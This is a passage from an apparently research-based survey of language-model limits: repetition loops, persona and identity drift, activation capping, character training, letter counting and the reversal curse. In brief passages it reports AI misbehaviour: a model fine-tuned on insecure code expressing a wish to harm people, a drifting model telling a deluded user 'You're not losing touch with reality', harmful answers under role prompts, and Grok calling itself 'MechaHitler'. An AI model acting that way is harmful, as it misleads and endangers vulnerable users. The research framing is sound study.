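Developers of reasoning models usually recommend a fairly high temperature to prevent loops. The example with five candidate steps shows how this helps. The table applies the temperature formula to the student's probabilities of 0.3 for restating and 0.14 for each candidate. The calculation assumes that the student faces the same choice until it takes the right step.

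| Temperature | Restating | Right step | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | never succeeds |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 6 |

A student that had learned the teacher's probabilities would need 1.4 tries on average at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature gets the weaker student out of its loop but doesn't help it identify the right step. The right step never gets more than one sixth of the probability, however high the temperature, because raising the temperature brings the probabilities of the six options closer together without changing their order.

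The transformer behaved the same way. In a version of the hard graph task whose training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, its walks at a temperature of 1 averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and it reached the goal in 72% of cases. In the task where its probabilities were only slightly off, its walks were as short as a perfect learner's. Pipis and colleagues conclude that temperature is a reasonable fix for small errors and a stopgap for large ones. Their results with real models are consistent with this. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students hardly looped but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

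### Why loops are hard to leave

The more a model repeats itself, the higher the probability it gives to repeating again. In both OpenThinker3 examples, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 once the final loop began. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this effect on the hard graphs by making one in a thousand training examples an endless loop. These examples barely changed the model's behaviour early in a walk, but after it had returned to the start several times, it was almost certain to return again.

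Sinha and colleagues' explanation of self-conditioning also applies to repetitive loops. If a computer log contains the same line 50 times in a row, the next line will probably be the same, and pretraining data include some texts like this.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that the models they examined attend mostly to the beginning of the text and to the last hundred or so tokens. Once a loop fills those recent tokens, little of the model's attention goes to anything but the loop and the beginning. The researchers also found that models repeat the same reasoning before they repeat themselves word for word, often with many sentences beginning "But" or "Wait". A detector built on the network's internal activations caught between 64% and 76% of such loops, typically 35 to 50 sentences before the exact repetition started. It also flagged 24–34% of responses that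 never looped, which is too many false alarms for software that would cut a response short.

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) calculates how long a loop lasts once it has begun. The text inside a loop is fixed, so the chance that the loop continues is the product of its tokens' probabilities. LeCun's formula for long outputs uses the same multiplication, but in a loop the user wants the model to deviate. If each token of a 20-token phrase has a probability of 0.99, the chance of 50 more copies is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. At 0.9999 per token, the chance is about 90%.

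Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced to avoid repetitive text, can make a loop permanent. With a threshold of 0.9, the software keeps only the most likely token whenever that token's probability is at least 0.9. If this is true of every token in the repeated phrase, the loop cannot end. Chen and Wang tested eleven open models on passages repeated up to 200 times. Depending on the model, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked in this way during the last ten repetitions measured. No passages were locked when the software could sample from all tokens.

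Turning top-p off makes little practical difference, however. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for 360 structured outputs, such as tables and lists, at a temperature of 0.6. With the developer's recommended settings, 59 looped until they reached the length limit. Without any sampling cut-off, 53 still did, because the tokens that would have ended the loop were possible but too unlikely to be picked before the limit.

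### Penalties during sampling

The software can also lower the scores of tokens that the text already contains. Chen and Wang show that this penalty eventually breaks a loop if it increases with each repetition, but that a loop can persist under any fixed penalty if the model becomes confident enough. With top-p at 0.9, a repeated token becomes the only one that can be chosen once the model gives it a probability of 0.9. Subtracting 1 from its score raises that threshold to 0.961, and subtracting 3 raises it to 0.9945.

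DRY, a sampler popular with people who run models locally, applies a penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the repeated passage. It restarts the measurement after every newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk to avoid damaging the text's layout. Structured data are full of these marks, so the measured passages stay short and the penalty stays small. In Chen and Wang's tests, all 199 loops that occurred under DRY had at most seven tokens between one mark and the next.

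Chen and Wang added a penalty based on how many times a continuation has already occurred, regardless of punctuation. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, loops fell from 167 to 34, and the number that reached the length limit fell from 150 to zero.

Penalties also suppress useful repetition, because a sampler applies them based only on whether tokens recur. DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, since derivations have to reuse expressions. Replacing DRY's length-based penalty with the new count restored the accuracy, and only one of the 1,800 outputs looped until it reached the limit. DRY also reduced the success rate on requests to repeat a text word for word from over 90% to about 10%, with or without the added count.

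### Training models not to loop

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (2026) describes how the company trained a small model to avoid looping in two stages of post-training. For preference training, the company generated six responses to each prompt. If any of them looped, it used a looping response as the bad example, even if another response scored lower. Early in the reinforcement learning that followed, it penalised repeated sequences of words.

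| After this stage | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| Extended pretraining | 15.74% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 14.98% |
| Preference training | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

Training on example answers barely changed the rate of looping, but the training stages that treated looping as bad nearly eliminated it. Reinforcement learning that doesn't aim to reduce looping may not help. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with a light round of reinforcement learning, and the two looped about equally often in the AIME tests.

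Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026, describes a more precise method. It collects looping responses and finds the token at which each one begins to repeat. It then takes up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's predictions and trains the model to prefer them at that position, while keeping the model's other probabilities close to what they were. The loops often began with common words such as "the" and "So", or with "Wait" and "Alternatively".

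The training cut the share of looping responses from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of one of Liquid AI's models, and from 22.9% to 1% in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Scores on standard tests also rose. The training taught the models no mathematics, so Liquid AI attributes the gain to problems they could already solve when they didn't get stuck. After the training, both models performed best at temperatures near zero. Much of the supposed benefit of a high temperature had come from avoiding loops.

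Training for too long with this method often created new loops. After one round, other tokens sometimes began to cause loops, so a second round could be useful. The company made these measurements itself, and it counts a passage as looping after four repeats, so its rates are not comparable with those of Pipis and colleagues. Another team has since reported similar results in *Jais 3* (2026), which covers six Arabic-centred models with between 0.9 billion and 375 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on example answers left the models prone to loops, and a short round of the same token-level training reduced the average rate from 13.8% to 1.2%.

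A model that rarely repeats itself exactly may still fail to finish its answers. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes suppressing repetition by editing the trained network directly. The improvement held up over long responses in the two smaller models. In the larger ones, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, hard factual questions often led instead to endless self-correction, and counting exact repeats misses many such failures. One model generated thousands of tokens about the title of a television episode. It wrote "I am looping" at one point but kept starting again.

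Lazaridis and colleagues point out that suppressing repetition does not give a model a fact it lacks. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" could end its response that way, so training models to abstain might help more in these cases than further training against repetition. Lazaridis and colleagues did not test this.

### Data or network?

Li and colleagues trace repetition to the training data. Other researchers trace it to *induction heads*, parts of the network that copy earlier text. If a passage contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", an induction head raises the probability that "Dalloway" comes next. The two explanations are compatible, since the network learns to copy from its training data. Vera Zúñiga cites earlier work showing that repeated training data damage induction heads in particular, and that the frequency of repeated word pairs affects whether these heads form.

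Li and colleagues trained their own models, which let them establish cause and effect but limited them to a few models of one kind. In September 2026 Vera Zúñiga, an independent researcher, instead compared 17 existing models. Each model started with two random tokens and repeatedly added the most likely next token, based on only the last two. Zúñiga counted how often a model ended up repeating a single token forever.

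The clearest comparison is between two families of transformers, Pythia and GPT-Neo, which the same laboratory trained on the same text. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model got stuck on one token from 43% of the starting pairs, compared with 5% for the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model. The difference persisted in larger models of both families. Most of the models in the two families tended toward the newline token, but Pythia usually followed a newline with another newline, while GPT-Neo continued with other text.

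So training text and model size alone do not determine whether a model gets stuck in this test. The study cannot show what else matters, because the two families also differ in their training schedules, the order of their data and how they divide text into tokens. Removing near-duplicate documents from Pythia's training data made almost no difference, but this is weak evidence against the data explanation, because the model was trained on much of the smaller collection twice, which put some repetition back.

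The test is also very different from a loop in a long chain of reasoning. In related work, Vera Zúñiga found that four of six models never got stuck on a single token when they could see the last 16 tokens instead of two. The paper states that a comparison of finished models cannot refute an experiment that changed the training data. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train several network designs on the same texts in the same order and vary only how repetitive those texts are.

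The OpenThinker3 results rule out the simplest data explanation, that a model loops only because its training data contain loops. The student looped far more than the teacher whose writing it learned from. The graph experiments show that data can cause looping without containing loops, if they contain ordinary steps backwards and forward steps that the student cannot learn well.

### Larger and commercial models

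Duan and colleagues tested open and commercial models on LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to cause loops. Some require calculating square roots or long divisions to as many as 500 digits. Others are puzzles and logical paradoxes that take more than a hundred steps. The prompt forbids skipping any step, so the looping rates are closer to a worst case than to everyday use.

Duan and colleagues found no clear relation between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. The figures from Duan and colleagues look different when one separates loops of digits from loops of sentences.

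| Model | Loops of digits | Loops of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 17% | 45% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 19% | 37% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 22% | 5% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 26% | 4% |

Sentence loops, which most resemble the loops in the AIME tests, became rarer as model size increased in both families. Digit loops did not become rarer, and in Qwen3 they became more common. Sentence loops occurred mostly in reasoning models, while digit loops also occurred in base models and ordinary chat models.

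With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of the LoopBench problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%. Nearly all of these were loops of digits. Neither model looped on the AIME problems or on a set of graduate-level questions. Both models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. The two autumn papers don't provide newer figures for such models, since Chen and Wang and Vera Zúñiga studied only open models.

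### Which kind of limit looping is

Looping is not a limit of computation in any useful sense. A model that uses greedy decoding and sees only its last 1,000 tokens must eventually repeat itself if it never stops, because there are only finitely many texts of that length. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ such texts, so their finite number cannot be why models get stuck within a few thousand tokens. A simple program can also detect a repeated passage and stop the model.

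The training objective explains part of the looping. A base model that predicts text well should assign a high probability to a long repetition continuing, so some of the growth in confidence inside a loop would occur even in a model with a low loss. The objective doesn't explain why the model enters the loop, because on the hard graphs a model with a lower loss would have predicted the correct step and would not have looped.

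Duan and colleagues suggest that loops of digits reflect a fundamental limitation in handling periodic sequences, because they appear in models with every kind of training. That would make them a limit of the architecture, but the evidence is thin. Training aimed at a fault may fix it even when ordinary training does not, and nobody in these studies trained a model to avoid loops of digits. The architecture is probably not the cause of sentence loops, since the rate of looping in Liquid AI's small model fell from 15.74% to 0.36% without a change to its network design.

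The remaining limit is practical, and training can reduce it with little compute. Once Liquid AI had found its examples, the token-level training took one to two hours on a single processor. Pipis and colleagues conjecture that some problems may be hard enough to make any model loop, however large. Their evidence comes from models that were not trained against looping, so a fair test would give much harder problems to a model that was, and would also count endless self-correction as a failure.

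## Why a model's identity shifts

A fault of identity often appears only when someone compares several answers or checks one against the facts, whereas a loop shows up within a single answer. The word "identity" also covers largely unrelated faults. A model may name the wrong developer, drift during a conversation away from the character its developers trained, or contradict itself across settings, for example by telling one user that it has no preferences and another that it prefers Python. An assistant that always gives its correct name can still drift or contradict itself.

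### One character among many

Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that role-play is a useful way to understand language models. To predict the next words of a speech, a novel or a forum quarrel during pretraining, a model has to learn how different people talk and what they want. A base model can therefore continue text in many voices, none of which is its own. Developers make an assistant by formatting text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and training the model until the Assistant's lines are the kind they want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this training selects and refines a character the model had already learned to write, rather than building one from nothing.

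In *the void*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argues that the character was also badly underwritten. Developers specified a few traits, such as being helpful and harmless, and left the rest open. The model fills the gaps with whatever people write about AI, which now includes a lot of text about earlier assistants.

Experiments on fine-tuning support the idea that training selects a character. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and in conversations unrelated to programming it began to express a wish to harm people. If training taught only separate habits, the effect should have stayed within programming. Marks and colleagues explain that somebody who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training moves the Assistant towards that sort of person. Their account also fits the finding that the same code did not have this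 wider effect when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, because writing it was then just following instructions.

Other evidence is weaker. Marks and colleagues point out that Claude writes of "our ancestors" and "our biology" when explaining why humans crave sugar. A character based on human writers would probably use these phrases, but most texts on the subject use them too, so a model could pick them up without playing a character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

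One commenter on *the void* objects that post-training swamps whatever a model picked up earlier. If there were only two possible characters, one good and one bad, more writing about dangerous AI might shift the odds between them by a factor of about four (a couple of bits), while post-training would shift them by far more. Another commenter answers that many characters would behave identically during post-training, so it cannot select among them, and the earlier text determines which one the model ends up with. The two views are compatible if post-training determines how a model behaves in the situations it covers and pretraining has more influence elsewhere. In that case, a model's character should be least stable in conversations unlike those covered in post-training.

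### Naming the wrong developer

In two surveys, about a quarter of models named the wrong developer. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) found confusion about identity in 7 of 27 models, and *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 claimed the wrong developer. The surveys covered different models and used different methods, so models may have improved between them even though the shares are similar.

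One suspected cause is distillation, since a model trained on Claude's answers may also learn to say that it is Claude. Lee and colleagues, in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), treat such false claims as a sign that one model learned from another. In *Just Ask*, models most often claimed falsely to come from OpenAI (five models), followed by DeepSeek and Anthropic (four each), and some claimed more than one developer. But these claims are poor proof of distillation. The web contains many of ChatGPT's answers, so a model can pick up the name even if its developer never distilled ChatGPT. A model can also make up a name, as Baidu's ERNIE did when it said that it came from "OpenCore AI". *I'm Spartacus* attributes the confusion more often to hallucination than to copying.

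A new model is also unlikely to learn its own name in pretraining, because most of the text was written before the model existed. Developers have to teach it the name afterwards.

Recent versions suggest that they can. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 models with 12 prompts that hid a question about the model's identity inside a puzzle, a story or a picture. If the model avoided the question, another model asked up to three follow-ups, each more direct than the last. They ran each prompt ten times. The table shows how often a model stated a false identity in the first person.

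| Family | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 61% (K2.5) | 11% (K2.6) |
| Qwen | 74% (3.5-Plus) | 14% (3.6-Plus) |

MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate, at 82%, and its successor M2.7 improved less than the other two families. GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast had rates near zero. The prompts were designed to mislead, and Krishna and Jain expect models to do adequately when a user simply asks who they are.

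Falls of 50 and 60 points between neighbouring versions are strong evidence that wrong self-naming is a practical limit. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers trained the newer models harder on their identity, but could not confirm it. The developers may instead have removed other assistants' self-descriptions from the training data. Removing them may help, because statements about an assistant in training text can change how a model behaves. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on sentences saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. To measure the effect of removing the self-descriptions, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with them and one without, and ask both who made them.

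Users surveyed in *I'm Spartacus* lost more trust over a model's confused identity than over its logical errors.

### Finding the assistant inside the network

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant's character in the network's *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) each play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, and a judge model sorted the 1,200 answers by how fully they took on the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the answers that took on the role, which gave them one point per role in a space with thousands of dimensions.

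They then looked for the directions in which these points differ most. In all three models, the main direction had bards, ghosts or tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers or analysts at the other. The models' ordinary answers, given without any role, lay close to the second end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

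Here $\bar{h}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation during ordinary answers, and $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over all the roles the model fully played. A later reply's position on the axis shows how close the model is to its usual character.

Pushing the activations along this direction changed how the models described themselves. When Qwen was instructed to act as a debugger and asked for its name, it normally gave its real name and developer. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

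The axis also affects base models. Lu and colleagues located it using answers from finished models, then applied it to the base versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and had them continue phrases such as "My job is to". Pushing the models towards the assistant end made their continuations describe a therapist or consultant more often and a religious purpose less often. This supports the claim that the assistant developed from human characters the model had already learned, though finding the axis in a base model's own writing would have been more direct evidence.

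### Why therapy drifts and coding does not

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had a leading model play the user in conversations about coding, writing, therapy and the philosophy of AI. For each of these four kinds, they invented five users with 20 topics each, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. The models being tested stayed close to their usual character in coding and writing but moved well away from it in therapy and philosophy.

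The reason seems to be what users ask for. The content of the user's latest message alone let the researchers predict between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply would fall on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Models stayed in character when users asked for checklists, technical explanations, edits or practical instructions. They slipped out of character when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings, demanded to know what their existence felt like, asked for a particular literary voice or confided something painful. Coding conversations consist mostly of the first kind of message.

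The word "drift" is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests that a character wears away with time. In one test, a prompt got Qwen to play a broker of inside information. After several ordinary how-to questions, its activations were back in the assistant's range, and in half of the reruns it refused the next harmful request. A conversation can still go steadily wrong if each reply encourages another message of the same kind. In one example, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that their family was worried, and Qwen told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality."

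A model that leaves its usual character is more likely to cause harm, but does not always do so. Lu and colleagues gave models a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further a model was from the assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the assistant end.

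### Limiting the activations

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep models in character by setting a minimum position on the axis, a method they call *activation capping*. At each chosen layer, the software replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position on the axis, with $v$ scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 10. If a reply is at 7, the bracket gives −3, and the formula adds three units of $v$ to bring it up to 10. A reply at 12 stays as it is.

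Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that tell the model to play a harmful character. Combined performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. In the conversation about consciousness, the capped Qwen gave more measured answers and did not reinforce the user's delusion.

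These figures probably overstate the benefit slightly, because the researchers chose the layers and the minimum using the same tests. Without capping, such prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would leave between 26% and 35% still succeeding. None of the benchmarks measured fiction or role-play, where users often want the model to leave the assistant's character. The method also requires access to the network's internals, so customers who use a model over the internet can't apply it themselves.

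Capping changes the network's calculations while it runs, without retraining it. It shows that the architecture can produce steadier behaviour, but the model would revert if a developer removed the cap. The experiments used simulated users and three models, none of which was a leading model or trained to reason at length.

### Drift in long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, report drift during coding, where Lu and colleagues found little. They collected 57 real sessions of people working with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. For the main comparison, they copied one session of 1,242 user turns at 12 points and gave each copy to 23 models from ten organisations. They asked the models to set the code aside and answer a personal question, such as which programming language was their favourite. Because they discarded each copy afterwards, the questions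 could not affect later measurements.

A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual cautious assistant. Ding and colleagues define the *drift gap* as

$$\Delta = \bar{J}_{\text{filler}} - \bar{J}_{\text{session}}$$

where $\bar{J}_{\text{session}}$ is the average score after the real session and $\bar{J}_{\text{filler}}$ is the average after meaningless text of the same length and layout. If a model scores 2.9 after the filler and 2.1 after the session, the gap is 0.8. The comparison rules out length alone as the cause.

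The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, and Opus 4.1, from the same company, had almost none. Whether a model reasons before answering did not explain the differences.

The two studies agree better than they seem to. Lu and colleagues measured activations while a model answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask about the model itself, and such questions moved models in the other study. Ding and colleagues also scored only the manner of the answers. When they pushed a model's activations along a direction of the kind Lu and colleagues measured, they did not reproduce those scores, so the two kinds of drift may differ inside the network.

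Coding agents regularly *compact* a long session by replacing its history with a summary. This did not reset the model's manner, and the gap changed by only 0.03 points on average over 169 compactions. The drift was already there at the earliest point measured in each session and later declined slightly. Passages from unrelated sessions, or the same session shuffled, had a similar effect. This suggests that the models respond to the general style of agent work in their context, not to anything that built up over hours.

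A single reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back to near the maximum score. But the reminder told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences and no opinions about the user, and the judge gave high scores to answers that said so. The recovery therefore mainly shows that the models still followed instructions. The reminder also showed how to format a command. On other formatting tasks, the full reminder worked no better than a similar message that did not mention the model's character. Ding and colleagues call the reminder a general aid to compliance.

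The size of the effect also depends on which model judges it. The main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165 over all 57 sessions, but scores from judges in five model families disagreed on whether the average was above zero, though they agreed on which models drifted more. Models still scored close to the maximum when asked directly who they were, after both the real sessions and the filler. The change was in whether they expressed preferences and how they talked, so naming "Python" as a favourite language is more a contradictory self-description than a loss of identity.

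### An agent that stopped being Paul

In February 2026, a personal agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. It also said it could not send messages on Discord, the chat service it was using. Fraile Navarro (2026) traces the cause in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*

The software turned out to be sending the description of Paul only on the first turn of a session, so on every later turn the model received the conversation but not the instruction to be Paul. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that heartbeats, automatic messages sent between conversations to prompt the agent to check for new tasks, had gradually caused it to lose the persona. But when the description stayed in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, none of 46 tests reproduced the fault, including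 one that replayed the original messages word for word.

He then tested this deliberately. None of the 20 sessions with the description on every turn failed, but 37 of the 40 with it only on the first turn did, and failures were no more common after fifteen heartbeats than after one. The conversation still mattered, since the agent remained Paul in all 20 tests where the last exchange before the description disappeared was a friendly one with a person. Putting the description back restored Paul in all ten tests where he tried it.

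An agent could also seem to recover when it had not. When the user contradicted it, the agent went back to normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had recovered in this way, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, compared with 17 out of 17 when the description was present. Most said they were Claude, which was strictly correct. The case covers only one model and one persona, but it shows that a model can have a persona's whole history in its context and still not speak as that persona.

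Li and colleagues gave a different reason in 2024 why models lose a persona set by their instructions. They found significant drift within eight rounds when two copies of Llama 2 talked to each other, and attributed it to falling attention to the system prompt as the text grows. If they are right, the drift comes from a weakness in the architecture. But in Fraile Navarro's tests, a newer model kept its persona every time it received the description, so models don't inevitably lose a persona in conversations of that length.

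### What models drift towards when they talk to each other

Conversations between models tend to converge on similar content when no person is involved. Anthropic reported in 2025 that in over 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with almost no words, a pattern it called the "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies with slightly more enthusiasm than the other showed, until the conversation contains little else.

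In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for such end states in seven models. They had two copies of a model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and mapped each reply to a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. The conversations started close together but moved apart, each model's into its own region. The same happened when the copies discussed the topic without taking sides, and repeated runs ended in similar regions.

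Ko and Geiping also calculate a separation score, which divides the average squared distance between two models' endings by the spread of one model's own endings. They take a score above 1 as a sign that a model's endings are separate from its nearest neighbour's. But the definition can be rewritten as

$$S(A) = 1 + \frac{W(B)}{W(A)} + \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W(A)}$$

where $W$ is the spread of a model's endings, $\mu$ is their average, and $B$ is the nearest other model. This can never be below 1, and two models with identical endings would score 2. The reported scores, from 1.50 to 4.08, are therefore poor evidence of separation. The paths of the conversations and the repeated runs are better evidence.

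When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's usual region, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku pulled its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. An end state that a model reaches repeatedly is a sign of a stable disposition, even if nobody intended it, and that disposition need not match the character its developers described.

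### Training a character

A prompt, a reminder or a cap has to be present every time the model runs. *Character training* tries to build the character into the model itself. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models to adopt 11 personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. They wrote principles for each character and trained the models partly on text in which the character reflects on itself. The trained characters withstood hostile prompts better and gave more coherent answers than characters created by a system prompt or by steering the model's activations.

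This is the most direct evidence that training can make a model's character more stable. But resisting a hostile prompt is different from staying steady through a fifteen-turn conversation about grief, so it is still unknown whether character training would have prevented the drift that Lu and colleagues measured.

Training can also change a model's character by accident, and for every user at once. Anthropic's *persona vectors* gives the example of xAI's Grok, which for a short time sometimes called itself "MechaHitler". Persona vectors are directions in the activations, like the Assistant Axis, but each stands for a single trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make up facts. According to Lu and colleagues, developers can use them to detect when fine-tuning has shifted a model's character, and possibly to prevent the shift by steering the model during training.

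In his replies to readers of *the void*, nostalgebraist asks for more ambitious character training. He wants developers to write a full character first and let helpfulness follow from it, and to stop teaching assistants to think of themselves as next-token predictors. One reader suggested training a model to be a real person with a large body of writing, such as Abraham Lincoln, as a test. If the faults disappeared, the vague description of the usual assistant would be the cause.

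Newer models have not become steadier in every respect. In the corpus comparison by Ding and colleagues, GPT-5.5 drifted more than Claude Opus 4.8. When they added newer models in September 2026, GPT-6 hardly drifted at all, while Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap they reported, at 1.20 points. Wrong self-naming, by contrast, fell sharply in two model families. A correct name is easy to specify and check, but developers may not agree whether an assistant should have a favourite programming language. nostalgebraist, whose 2026 post appears in Gwern's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory*, thinks assistant personas seem "increasingly incoherent", though the post's title calls these observations subjective.

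### Does reliable work need a stable identity?

Natangelo (2025) argues in *The Narrative Continuity Test* that present architectures cannot give a model a lasting identity at any scale. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the software has to send it the whole conversation each time. Natangelo lists five things that a lasting partner in conversation would need: memory, persistent goals, self-correction, a stable voice and a stable role. He doesn't count notes that the software stores and puts back into the prompt as memory, because the model retrieves them instead of retaining them.

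The account of how the models work is correct. But putting Paul's description back into the prompt was enough to restore Paul, and a user could not have distinguished this from the model having retained him. If continuity requires the model to store something internally, however much its behaviour improves, then the claim about architecture is true by definition and is little evidence about reliability.

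Natangelo's examples also combine faults that can occur separately. In one, an assistant forgets that a user has a food allergy, but an assistant with an unchanging personality could forget it just as easily. Ding and colleagues found a similar separation in their coding sessions. Despite the drift in its manner, a model chose more accurate details for its next tool call with a real Claude session in its context than with an unrelated session. This was because the Claude session contained the files and errors the model was working on. The drift did cause problems outside tool use. When asked for a single command with no introduction, the four Anthropic models in the main comparison broke the format more often after the session, though newer models mostly managed such tasks.

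The case for stability is much stronger in therapy and similar conversations, since the harmful replies that Lu and colleagues recorded came as the models left their usual character. The model's conduct has to stay constant there, including its willingness to tell a distressed user to talk to other people. Its name and manner matter less, unless the user has relied on them. Fraile Navarro gives the example of patients who confide in a named health assistant over months. If the software lost the persona, it might still answer politely, and the patients would not know anything had changed.

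## What became of other limits once called fundamental

Critics have also taken failures at simple tasks, such as counting the letters in a word or solving a children's puzzle, as signs that language models lack something basic. Later models succeeded at several of these tasks, but it was seldom clear that larger networks were the reason.

### Counting letters

In 2024 most LLMs answered that "strawberry" contains two r's. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) attributes this to tokens and concludes that a model "cannot reason over the word". GPT-4o, for example, receives "strawberry" as "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024). Other words also caused errors. In a test described in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), GPT-4o had to count the r's in 7,790 English words and failed on a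 significant share.

The primer also gives a workaround, which suggests that tokens are not the whole reason models miscount letters. If a user first asks GPT-4 to list the letters of "strawberry" in order, and then asks how many r's are in the list, the model answers correctly. It had learned the spelling from its training text but failed to use it when it answered at once. If tokens were the whole reason, miscounting would be a limit of the architecture, and every model that reads tokens would do it.

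Reasoning models take this extra step by themselves, as DeepSeek-R1 did when counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet miscounted them much as DeepSeek-V3 had, and Kalai and colleagues recorded answers as high as 7. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, correctly counted the Rs in "strawberry" in 2024 but took about 22 seconds.

Splitting words into tokens may not be the main reason models miscount letters. *CharBench* (2025) reports that models' success at counting depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred, and less on how the word was split. This suggests that keeping count is hard for a model that doesn't write anything down.

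By March 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers, said that models miscounted the letters in "strawberry" "until recently". Models still read tokens rather than letters, so one that answers without spelling the word out may still miscount.

### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues showed in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that language models often can't. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They reworded each fact 30 times but kept its order the same, with the name first for some facts and the description first for others. Then they gave the model one half of each fact and asked for the other.

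| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the training text had put the name first, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. This was true of models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Berglund and colleagues also included other facts in both orders so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed, but this didn't help.

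The fault is in how models store what they learn in training. GPT-4 readily answers a question about B when the prompt contains "A is B".

The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parents it had named, it identified the child only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence than the results on invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained the model to avoid questions about private individuals.

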